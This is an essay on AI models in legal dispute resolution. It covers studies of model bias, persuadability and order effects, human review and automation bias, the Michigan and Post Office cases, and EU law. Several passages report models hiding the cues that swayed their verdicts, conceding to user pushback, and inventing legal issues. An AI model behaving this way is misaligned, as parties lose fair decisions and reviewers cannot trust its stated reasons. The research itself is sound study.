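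A long trial produces more text than the judge model can easily use, so a separate model summarises the important stages for it. Replacing that summariser with a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, cut the score from 5.47 to 5.00 with the same judge model. The AAA's AI Arbitrator also summarises the parties' cases before it analyses them. If a summary leaves out the homeowner's point that the email was about another job, a better model at the next stage may not put it back.

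The scoring has two weaknesses. It does not separately measure whether the judge model found the right facts, so a judgment could get the sum right even if it relied on the wrong party's account. In the main version, the same model also wrote and marked the judgments, which is particularly worrying given what researchers found when they compared a model's marks with those of human examiners.

### Drafts that look right

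Members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes about public contracts, have to pass an exam. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) describes how three language models took the exam in 2025, after the real candidates had finished and under the same time limits. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (April 2025), Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet (May 2025) and Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model. They answered 50 test questions and then wrote a judgment on a case they had not seen. Unlike the human candidates, they could search statutes and past rulings.

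The case scenario supplied the facts, so this tested how well the models applied the law to a given account. GPT-4.1 scored 74% on the questions and Bielik 70%. Claude scored 40%, with 20 of the 50 questions right, but it ran out of time after 30. None of them passed the written part, which had a pass mark of 50 out of 100.

The researchers also had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, mark the same three drafts. They gave it a correct legal analysis of the case and marking criteria based on the examiners' own.

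| Draft written by | Factual analysis (of 30): examiners | Factual analysis: GPT-4o | Total (of 100): examiners | Total: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 27 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8 | 27 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 4 | 25 | 8 | 85 |

The examiners gave each of the three drafts zero out of 30 for its use of legal provisions, but GPT-4o gave each one 28. It also rated the best draft almost the same as one that the examiners thought barely intelligible.

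Karp and colleagues report that the drafts initially seemed legally valid even to the examiners, and that GPT-4.1's was nearly indistinguishable in style from a professional's. On a closer reading, the examiners found that GPT-4.1 had invented a problem that was not in the case and filled out its reasoning with rulings on other subjects. The GPT-4.1 and Claude drafts received low marks for how they used the facts. Their factual statements were generally accurate, but mostly copied from the scenario.

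The same models did much better at picking out simple details. On 101 cases, GPT-4.1 averaged more than 98% accuracy on details such as whether a party had paid the fee and when the deadline started. Part of this accuracy was easy to reach, since only 4% of the appeals were late and a program that called every appeal on time would have been right 96% of the time. Still, a person can check such details against the file in seconds.

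The researchers had the program assume that a party had met any formal requirement the scenario did not mention, such as attaching a power of attorney. That is sensible in an exam, where the omission probably means nothing, but it would matter a great deal in a contested case. In the builder's case, a program with a similar default would assume that the missing conversation on site took place, and he would get $18,000. The researchers' program was more careful with substantive complaints. It had one label for those that were unfounded and another for those it could not decide because facts were missing.

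The failing marks are weak evidence of how current models would perform. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet are both well over a year old, the test used only one written case, and some of the errors came from how the researchers had set up the search for legal sources. The examiners also knew that software had written the drafts, although they said this did not affect their marks. A newer model might pass, but the finding about appearances would still apply, because better writing makes a bad judgment harder to spot.

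### The quality of the advocate

Some parties argue better than others, and a good decision-maker has to respond to a strong argument without simply rewarding the better writer. Suttle and Lillis tested this on 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A dissent shows that competent judges could reach either result. They used a model to summarize each case briefly, so the facts were settled and only the law was in dispute.

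Four models acted as advocates and wrote a total of 1,200 arguments. Twenty model set-ups acted as judges. Most of the models were from 2025, and some set-ups used the same model with more or less time to reason. Each judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named a winner. There were about 24,000 trials.

The advocates appeared at random on either side, so a judge unaffected by the quality of the argument should have let each one win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure how far the results depart from that:

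persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

Here n is the number of trials between two advocates, and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials each won. If one wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, persuadability is 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25. Persuadability can range from 0 to 0.5.

Every judge could be persuaded to some degree. Averaged over all pairings, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of trials, depending on the judge. In the most uneven pairing, the range was 63% to just over 90%.

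Some of this gap is legitimate, because a better advocate may notice a point that the other missed. To test how much missed points mattered, the researchers gave the advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. If missed points fully explained the gap, the summary should have closed most of it, but it made only a small difference. The judge models also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of the two law graduates ranked it last. So the models were responding to something in the writing that the graduates did not think important.

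The number of points each side made influenced some AI judges. When one side made more points than the other, the small Qwen3-8B model with reasoning switched on favoured the side with more points 59% of the time, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side with fewer in about 55% of trials.

This would be harder to defend in a dispute about facts. A well-written submission does not make it more likely that the homeowner ordered the work. If the builder drafts his statement with a new model and the homeowner drafts hers with an old free one, the difference in polish could affect a decision that should depend on an email.

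The researchers then ran a one-sided version. They first asked each judge for an answer with no arguments, then gave it a single argument for the opposite result. GPT-5.1 changed its answer 17% of the time, and DeepSeek's reasoning model 74%. Services that work from one party's documents, such as the AAA's Resolution Simulator, would be exposed to this, as would any case in which the homeowner files nothing.

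The way an opposing argument was presented also affected how often models changed their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% of trials when given only the opposing argument, but in 55% when the conversation included its own earlier answer, followed by the same argument as a reply from the user. For GPT-5.1, the rate fell from 17% to 11%. So when a tribunal member objects to a draft and the model immediately concedes, the member learns very little about who is right.

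### Changes that should not matter

Suttle and Lillis also presented the two parties in reverse order for the trials between the strongest and weakest advocates. The table shows six of the 20 judges.

| Judge | Stronger advocate's win rate, most uneven pairing | Answer changed when order reversed | Gives its usual answer with no arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro for the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 92% |
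| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 97% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 87% | 24% | 88% |
| Magistral Small | 72% | 38% | 71% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 72% |

(For models tested with more than one setting, the table uses the one with more reasoning, except for GPT-5 nano.)

The last column shows the results of giving the same model the same case repeatedly, with nothing changed. Even the most consistent model sometimes gave a different answer.

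This makes the figures for order harder to interpret. If a model gives its usual answer 92% of the time, two identical runs will disagree in roughly 8% to 15% of cases, depending on whether the inconsistency is spread across all the cases or concentrated in a few. So the 11% for Gemini may be little more than ordinary variation between runs. Claude is more consistent, and two identical runs should disagree only about 3% to 6% of the time, yet reversing the order changed 18% of its answers. The comparison is rough, because the repeated runs did not include arguments, which may have made the cases more evenly balanced.

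The stronger advocate won least often when GPT-5 nano was the judge, mainly because the model could not tell which argument was better. Reversing the order changed its answer more often than a coin toss would have, and in the one-sided test it switched 82% of the time. These results show why a single measure can mislead, since the low win rate alone could be mistaken for independent judgment.

Some models also favoured one position over the other. Mistral Small chose the party presented second in 65% of trials, and DeepSeek's reasoning model chose the first in 57%. In most procedures the claimant files first, so this bias would consistently favour either claimants or respondents. A tribunal could run each file twice with the parties swapped and, if the answers differ, send the case to a person who has seen neither answer. This would add only one run per file, but it would not catch a model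 that misreads the evidence the same way both times.

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) ran a much larger test, using details that the law treats as irrelevant. It started from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial online, to produce 177,100 versions. It excluded offences for which the detail could legally matter, so it did not vary occupation in bribery cases, for example. The facts of the crime were again settled, and each of 16 models only had to choose a sentence.

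With the models set to be as predictable as possible, changing an irrelevant detail changed the sentence in more than 15% of cases on average. That figure counts any change in either direction, so it includes some random variation. To find real bias, the researchers looked for details that consistently pushed sentences up or down. They tested 96 values of these details, and at a 10% significance threshold about ten would appear to matter by chance. In 14 of the 15 models in the main analysis, more values mattered than chance could explain.

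The biases often matched those that earlier studies had found in human courts. Women generally got shorter sentences where the defendant's sex made a difference, and people registered in rural areas got longer ones where household registration did. Hu and colleagues also found that the models whose sentences were closest to the real ones tended to be more biased. This would be expected if the models had learned from real judgments, and it is a serious problem for anyone who uses those judgments as the standard for correct answers.

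None of the models was very accurate. On average, they missed the real sentence by about 65 months. Most were small or medium-sized models without the step-by-step reasoning that later ones use, so newer models may well be more accurate. It is less clear that they would be less biased, since the newer models in the sample were not noticeably fairer than the older ones.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) suggests that reviewers often can't catch such influences by reading the model's reasons. In the experiment, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku compared pairs of texts, not legal cases. When the researchers added superficial cues about matters such as a text's source or date, the models often changed their verdicts without mentioning the cue. Suttle and Lillis noticed a different mismatch, in which a judge model occasionally ruled for the party that its own reasoning had gone against.

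### Compared with human judges

People are inconsistent too, so a model's error rate means little without a human rate to compare it with. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 American federal judges. The case was a fictional appeal by a defendant in an international war crimes trial. The experiment varied how sympathetically the file portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

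Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. For the judges, sympathy made a difference and precedent had no clear effect. Legal scholars would call the model "formalist", because it followed legal rules strictly, and the judges "realist", because broader considerations influenced them. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture by Posner, uses the same contrast to introduce his series of experiments.

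This result appears to favour the model, since a defendant's likeability is not a legal reason to let him off. It seems to conflict with the Chinese sentencing study, where irrelevant personal details did change the outcome, but the two studies are not strictly comparable. The Chinese study used 1,100 files and asked for a sentence in months, which leaves much more room for small influences than a single appeal about whether a conviction should stand. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and a newer model could behave differently.

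Neither study shows how a model treats a sympathetic witness. In the war crimes case, the defendant's character was irrelevant to the legal question. In the builder's case, the tribunal may have to decide whether the homeowner is telling the truth about a conversation, partly from how honest she seems. A rule against being influenced by the parties would not help, because the tribunal has to form a view about at least one of them.

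In each of the 15 split appeals, senior judges read the same record and came to different conclusions. Because the researchers chose these appeals for their dissents, the sample does not show how often judges disagree in general, but it does show that disagreeing with a court is not always a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a clear preference in 13 of the 15 cases and sided with the winning party in only six of those 13. If these had been disputes about facts, at least some of its preferences would have been plainly right or wrong, but nobody can say which are right when judges are divided on a question of law.

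Order affects people too, including Hastie's mock jurors. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that order effects are common in legal decisions, and evidence that judges are inconsistent when they make numerical judgments. It is therefore unfair to judge a model's 17% or 18% as though a person would score zero.

A direct comparison is difficult because a judge remembers a file after reading it. Researchers have to give different versions to two groups of judges and compare the averages, which don't show how often an individual judge would have changed their mind. A model doesn't remember earlier runs unless someone supplies them, so it can decide the builder's case afresh a hundred times in an afternoon.

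## Whether human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes

Language models will misinterpret some evidence, and most plans for using them in disputes rely on a person to catch the mistakes before a decision takes effect. How well this works depends on what the reviewer can see and do, and on how people behave after a machine gives them an answer.

### What a reviewer needs

To check the AI's draft effectively, the tribunal member in the builder's dispute would need to read the email itself, because a summary may already reflect one interpretation of "go ahead as discussed". The member would also need some knowledge of how builders and clients agree changes, time to compare the email with both statements, and authority to reject the draft without being penalised.

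That condition is easy to overlook because the penalty for disagreeing is rarely explicit. A member can sign a draft in a minute, but one who rejects it may have to write new findings, miss a monthly target and explain to a manager why a small case took all afternoon. An arbitrator paid a fixed fee, as in the AAA's procedure, also earns less per hour by disagreeing.

Access to the record is a bigger problem in large cases. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, a British government announcement from July 2026, says that the average fraud case contains over 4 million documents and that police are to use AI to review and summarise evidence. Nobody can read 4 million documents, so a reviewer will mostly see what the software has selected. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* points out that the document helping the defence may be a harmless-looking email whose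 importance is clear only in context. If the software ranks that email as irrelevant, the reviewer may never open it. The builder's case doesn't have this problem, since anyone can read the whole file in a few minutes.

### Why people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to adopt a wrong statement, or to miss a problem because it isn't in the machine's output. For example, a tribunal member might accept a wrong statement in an AI-written draft that an email approved extra work. The member might also fail to consider which job the email was about because the draft doesn't raise the question.

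Anchoring is a different effect, in which a figure or conclusion that a person sees first pulls their own estimate towards it, even if they are trying hard to be accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and AI, lists several experiments in which judges or jurors showed this effect. In one German experiment, published in 2006, legal professionals rolled loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of nine chose about eight months on average, and those who rolled a three chose about five. The dice obviously had nothing to do with the crime. A draft award is about the case and may well be right, so it is harder to disregard.

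Automation bias and anchoring probably need different remedies. More time and a reminder to check should reduce automation bias. They may do less about anchoring, because even a careful member who has a draft is still asking whether its answer is acceptable, which is easier than working out the answer. When the evidence is close, as in the builder's case, a reasonable person could accept either answer.

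### How review can add errors

Reviewers can also change a draft that was right. Suppose the machine's error rate is e, the reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong drafts, and the reviewer spoils a share f of the correct ones. Then:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the machine's errors that the reviewer leaves uncorrected, and the second is the errors the reviewer adds. The table applies the formula to 1,000 cases, with a reviewer who corrects 40% of wrong drafts and introduces errors into 3% of correct ones. All the rates are illustrative.

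| | Machine wrong in 10% of cases | Machine wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong drafts the reviewer corrects | 40 | 8 |
| Correct drafts the reviewer spoils | 27 | 29 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 87 | 41 |
| Final error rate | 8.7% | 4.1% |

With the weaker machine, all that reviewing removes only 13 errors. With the better machine, the same reviewer doubles the number of errors.

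Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more drafts than they spoil. If e is the machine's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and f is the share of correct drafts the reviewer spoils, then ec must be larger than (1 − e)f, so e must be larger than f ÷ (c + f). For a reviewer who catches 40% of errors and spoils 3% of correct drafts, the threshold is 0.03 ÷ 0.43, or about 7%. If the machine's error rate is 2%, a reviewer who catches 40% of errors must spoil fewer than about 0.8% of the correct drafts for review to reduce errors.

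A good machine's work can still be worth reviewing. The rates can change, and a reviewer who changes a finding only when an exhibit contradicts it might spoil very few drafts. The formula also counts every error equally, although an invented exhibit is worse than a wrong call on closely balanced evidence. But c may fall as machines improve, because the remaining mistakes are likely to be hard to see. And for contested facts, nobody has a good estimate of e, so a tribunal can't tell which column of the table applies.

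### Judges who saw a risk score

The best measurements of human review come from bail hearings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chose between releasing an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and setting cash bail. A scoring tool called the Public Safety Assessment used the person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they would miss court, commit a crime or commit a violent crime. A formula turned the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 randomly selected cases and not in the other 943.

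The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% of those where the judge did not, so the high match rate is not in itself evidence of deference. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate at which judges followed the recommendation, but in the trial's own table that is the match rate when the judge had not seen it.) Seeing the recommendation raised the match rate by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2 points, so the increase is unlikely to be chance.

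Even so, it made no difference to how often the judge was wrong. A judge can err by releasing someone who then offends, or by demanding cash from someone who would have behaved without it. Nobody can observe the second error, because nobody sees how that person would have behaved on a signature bond. But random assignment means that both groups contain roughly the same share of people who would have behaved. If the judge released 20 more of these people in one group, the judge must have demanded cash unnecessarily from about 20 fewer. The researchers could therefore compare the two groups' error rates without knowing either rate.

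They also estimated that following the tool's recommendation every time would have produced more errors than the judge made for missed court dates and for violent crime, mainly because it would have set cash bail for more people who did not need it. Replacing the judge with a language model would also have made the decisions worse. So the judge prevented many of the tool's errors. But the judge did just as well without seeing the tool's advice, which suggests that the benefit came from the judge's own judgment and not from skill at checking a machine.

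Sentencing is harder to study because courts rarely allow randomised trials. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, examined a risk score Virginia introduced for sentencing. The score influenced judges' decisions. According to an earlier version of the paper, they gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. Yet the researchers found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

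Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted judges' departures from the score. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black defendants got longer ones. Some of these departures may be deliberate. A judge can know that a 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend and still think that youth deserves mercy. A tribunal deciding whether the homeowner ordered the work can't justify a departure this way, because mercy has no bearing on what she meant by an email.

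In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, which the same review summarises, a minority improved on the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people facing violent charges or with aggravating circumstances in the file. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. The sample is small, but it suggests that having more information than the machine helps only if the reviewer knows which extra details matter.

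Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence shows no over-reliance and should ease fears of automation bias. Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, is much more pessimistic. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot oversee algorithms reliably. He also argues that policies that assume otherwise can create a false sense of security and let vendors and policymakers avoid responsibility for the harm algorithms cause.

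These positions are closer than they seem, because the review's evidence is mostly about how often judges depart from the tool, while Green asks whether people protect anyone from its errors. Judges who often override the tool are clearly not accepting everything it recommends, but they may be overriding it in the wrong cases. Green's conclusion still seems too strong for Wisconsin, where keeping the judge was better than following the tool. He is more persuasive when he argues that before an agency relies on human reviewers, it should have evidence that they catch errors.

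All of this research is about risk scores, and it may not carry over to disputed evidence. A score is a number without an argument, so a judge still has to write or state a decision, whereas a draft award comes with reasons and citations, and the reviewer can just sign it. A court also learns when a defendant misses a court date, but a tribunal that misreads the homeowner's email will probably never find out. These differences suggest that automation bias is more likely with drafts than with scores, but the research did not test this.

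Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review excludes software that writes documents. The Polish examiners who found errors in three models' exam judgments partly fill this gap by showing that experts can catch such errors. But those examiners knew that software had written the drafts and were assigned to look for faults, which may not be true of reviewers in a busy office. In October 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that their staff had used AI tools on orders that the judges later withdrew because of errors. Both said that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. These incidents show that review can be skipped, but not how often reviewers miss errors when they do check.

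### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment fraud cases allow a rare comparison between findings a machine made alone and findings in which staff took part. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to identify people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. In many cases the program also made the fraud finding and set the penalty. In others it flagged the case for staff involvement. The cases involving staff also included contact with the claimant, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017).

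The agency later reviewed the findings that people had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

(Many accounts give an error rate of 93%. That figure, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported, covers only the first batch of cases.)

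The investigators appear to have roughly halved the error rate, but the figures can't establish this. The investigators didn't receive cases at random, so they may have had the ones with better evidence. The table also includes only cases that ended in a penalty, so it omits any successes in which an investigator cleared someone.

Suppose that 85 of every 100 flags were wrong in both groups. Investigators who kept all 15 sound findings would have had to clear about 73 of the 85 people wrongly flagged, or 86%, to bring the error rate among the remaining findings down to 44%. But the table would look the same if investigators cleared nobody and received better-founded cases, so their true catch rate could have been almost anything.

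An error rate of 44% is terrible for findings of fraud. In an interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency traced 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement to averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. This could make someone who claimed benefits only after losing a job appear to have been hiding wages. Robodebt involved the same mistake over a longer period.

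An investigator with only the quarterly total had no evidence against that picture, and the agency noted that employers were often slow to supply weekly figures. Averaging was also the agency's practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it, so an investigator who objected would have been disagreeing with the agency as well as the software. In another 15% of the reversals, reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new. The investigators seem to have lacked parts of the record and, at least on averaging, the authority to disagree.

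In its final statement, which covers both groups, the agency gives a different main reason for the reversals. It says that in most of them, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. If that is right, the program often identified overpayments correctly but was wrong about intent, which wage records can hardly show.

The figures also suggest that appeals are an unreliable way to catch mistakes. Only 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7%, went through an appeal, and the person did not appeal in the other 62,784. When the agency reviewed those unappealed cases, it reversed the fraud finding in roughly 44,000 of them, or 70%. The people affected waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024).

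### The Post Office's accounts

Most of the Michigan findings never came before a court, but British courts convicted hundreds of people on faulty computer data. Post Office branches used accounting software called Horizon. When a branch held less cash than Horizon showed, the subpostmaster who ran it had to account for the shortfall, and the Post Office often accused them of theft or false accounting. Faults in the software could make it show a shortfall when no money was missing.

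The law made such accusations hard to answer. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on a computer's record to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed the section, courts in England and Wales went back to presuming that a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. In *Computer says guilty* (2023), the legal commentator David Allen Green explains that, as a result, a recorded shortfall became evidence of an actual shortfall, and the defendant had to show that the computer was at fault.

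Suppose that in one year, across all branches, theft causes ten large shortfalls and software faults cause another ten. There is then an even chance that theft caused a given recorded shortfall, which is far from proof beyond reasonable doubt. In practice, the presumption that the software worked correctly means assuming that none of the shortfalls came from software faults until the defendant proves otherwise.

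*The presumption that computers are reliable*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, explains that a defendant needs only a little evidence to displace the presumption, after which the prosecution must prove that the computer was reliable. But a subpostmaster could see the balance on the screen and not the error logs, which the Post Office and its supplier held. The judges and juries had time and full authority to acquit, but they didn't have the logs they needed to assess the computer's reliability.

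The presumption was not the only cause. In its January 2025 announcement, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million resisting the subpostmasters' claim that Horizon was faulty. The High Court ruled against the Post Office on the software's reliability in December 2019. The ministry points out that a new rule would not stop a party from misleading the court. But it would have made the Post Office produce evidence about Horizon before a subpostmaster had to find a fault in it.

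Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) invited views on changing the presumption. The ministry worried that proving every device reliable would delay trials, and suggested treating text messages differently from evidence that software generates. *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025) proposed three levels of scrutiny, with the burden on the prosecution.

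In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to bring back section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). JUSTICE, a law reform charity, argues in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) that AI and deepfakes make the amendment more important. By March, Chakrabarti had a new version that would abolish the presumption and require court rules to give defendants a reasonable opportunity to challenge computer evidence. Peers understood that the government preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules alone. In the debate on 10 March, Baroness Kidron called that a "quick fix" and asked how a defendant could prove a glitch without proper access to the system. The presumption was still law at that point.

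Software that interprets evidence makes her question harder to answer. An expert with the logs could demonstrate Horizon's faults. But if a model reads "go ahead as discussed" as approval for the extra work, it may be working as its developers intended, in which case no log will show a fault.

### Designs for better review

A tribunal could ask the reviewing member to decide before seeing the machine's draft, so that the draft can't anchor their judgment. It could then send the cases where the member and the machine disagree to a second member. Suppose the first member and the machine are each wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases, they will disagree about 18 times and share a wrong answer about once. If the second member gets three-quarters of the disagreements right, the final error rate is about 5.5%. But errors are often related, because the same well-written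 statement can mislead both a person and a model. If the first member also makes half of the machine's errors, the final rate rises to about 7.5%.

Deciding before reading the draft, however, gives up most of the time the draft was supposed to save. As a compromise, the member could write down answers to one or two questions before reading it. In the builder's case, these could be which job the email was about and what in the file shows it.

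Links from each finding to the exhibit behind it are easy to add and make misquotations easy to catch, but like the citations in the AAA's drafts, they help less with judging what an exhibit means. They also draw attention to the evidence the draft used. It would help if the draft also had to list the exhibits that count against each finding and any evidence the finding needs but the file lacks, such as an account of the conversation on site from someone other than the builder.

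Airports test their security staff by projecting images of fictional weapons into real X-ray scans. A tribunal could likewise insert deliberate errors into some drafts, as long as it removes them before issuing a decision. This is the most direct way to estimate c, although it takes a fair number of drafts. A member who catches 8 of 20 seeded errors has a catch rate of 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 19% and 64%. Pooling results from many members would narrow that range. The seeded errors must also resemble real ones, because a member who catches a wrong date may still not notice that the email was about another job. To estimate f, the tribunal would need to count how often members spoil drafts that it knows are correct, perhaps from staged cases.

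Publishing how often reviewers change the draft takes almost no effort, but even a rate well above zero can mislead. The reviewer in the table above changes 67 of 1,000 drafts from the weaker machine and lowers the error rate from 10% to 8.7%. A reviewer who changed 67 drafts at random would raise it to about 15.4%. The override rate would be 6.7% in both cases. If managers set a target for the rate, reviewers can also meet it by rewording sentences, which is another reason to count only changed findings and outcomes.

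In a sampling audit, the tribunal picks closed cases at random and has someone else decide them from the original exhibits, without seeing the draft or the decision. This covers people who never appealed, the great majority in Michigan. To measure an error rate of about 9% to within three percentage points, an auditor would need around 340 cases. A large tribunal could manage that, but a service with a few dozen awards has too few cases.

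An audit measures how often a second careful person disagrees with the first, since it can't reveal the truth about a contested conversation. The auditor would also have to draw on a fuller record than the first reviewer had. In Michigan, an auditor who averaged the same quarterly wage totals again would have confirmed thousands of false findings. An audit helps the people in the sample only if the tribunal can reopen their cases, which an arbitrator under the AAA's rules, for example, cannot do.

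## Where the law requires a human decision, and when assistance becomes delegation

Seeded errors and audits cost money, and a tribunal or arbitration provider can skip them unless somebody requires proper review. Legislators have begun to regulate software that helps decide disputes, mostly by placing duties on the companies that build it and the bodies that use it. A much older rule against delegation also bars judges and arbitrators from handing to someone or something else a judgment they must make personally. Neither body of law is very specific about what the decision-maker must do with the evidence.

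### The European Union's AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Point 8(a) of Annex III lists systems intended to help a judicial authority in "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and in applying the law to the facts. It also lists systems intended for similar use in alternative dispute resolution, including arbitration. Because the list includes interpreting facts, software that interprets a phrase such as "go ahead as discussed" for a judge can be high-risk even if it never proposes who should win.

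Under Recital 61, part of the Act's preamble, a dispute-resolution tool counts only when the outcome has legal effects for the parties, which includes an arbitral award but not a mediator's non-binding suggestion. The recital adds that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". But recitals guide interpretation without creating duties, and the Act's list of banned practices does not include automated judgments.

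The high-risk classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do. A general chatbot may therefore fall outside point 8(a), even when a judge uses it for the same task as a system that is covered. Article 25 partly closes this gap, because anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. But a judge who asks a chatbot one question about an email probably does not change its intended purpose in this way.

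Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision, and meets one of four conditions. These include performing a narrow procedural task or a task that is only preparatory to the assessment. Recital 53 gives indexing, searching and translating documents as examples of preparatory tasks. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

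Software that sorts the builder's exhibits by date would probably qualify for the exemption. A tool that summarises them is harder to classify. A summary containing the sentence "the homeowner wrote 'go ahead as discussed' on 3 May" helps prepare a finding, but one containing "the homeowner approved the extra work on 3 May" comes close to making one. The same tool could produce either sentence. The provider is the first to judge whether the exemption applies and has to document that assessment, but a regulator may not look at it until something goes wrong.

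Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires whoever uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

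These provisions cover two things a reviewer needs, skill and authority. They do not mention time, although "support" might include it, and do not require the reviewer to look at the evidence behind the output. A provider could also try to reduce automation bias by displaying a warning, which would probably have little effect. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no similar rule for findings of fact in a legal dispute.

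Article 86 would give the homeowner one useful right. It lets people ask what part a high-risk system played in a decision that was based on its output and that significantly and adversely affects them. She could learn from the explanation that software drafted the finding about her email, but it would not reopen the award.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, July 2026).

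### Automated decisions under data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions if a contract makes the processing necessary, legislation authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Someone who consented can still demand human intervention, give their own view, and contest the decision. Only individuals have the Article 22 right, so the homeowner has it but a building company would not.

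Under guidelines that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018, a decision still counts as based "solely" on automated processing if an employee merely signs whatever the software produces. The regulators wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the person reviewing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it and should consider all the relevant data. That last condition comes closer than anything in the AI Act to requiring a reviewer to examine the exhibits.

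The EU's Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (C-634/21, December 2023), holding that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score, and SCHUFA would not disclose how it had weighed the person's data. It argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision. The court reasoned that this view would leave the applicant without a remedy, because the agency would not be the decision-maker and the bank would not know how the agency had reached the score.

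A losing party could try the same argument about a draft award. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Arbitrators may similarly approve almost all drafts, though perhaps because the drafts are good. The gap that worried the court is also smaller in arbitration, because the award comes with reasons and the arbitrator can see the record. Applying *SCHUFA* to awards would be new, although its principle fits an arbitrator who signs every draft.

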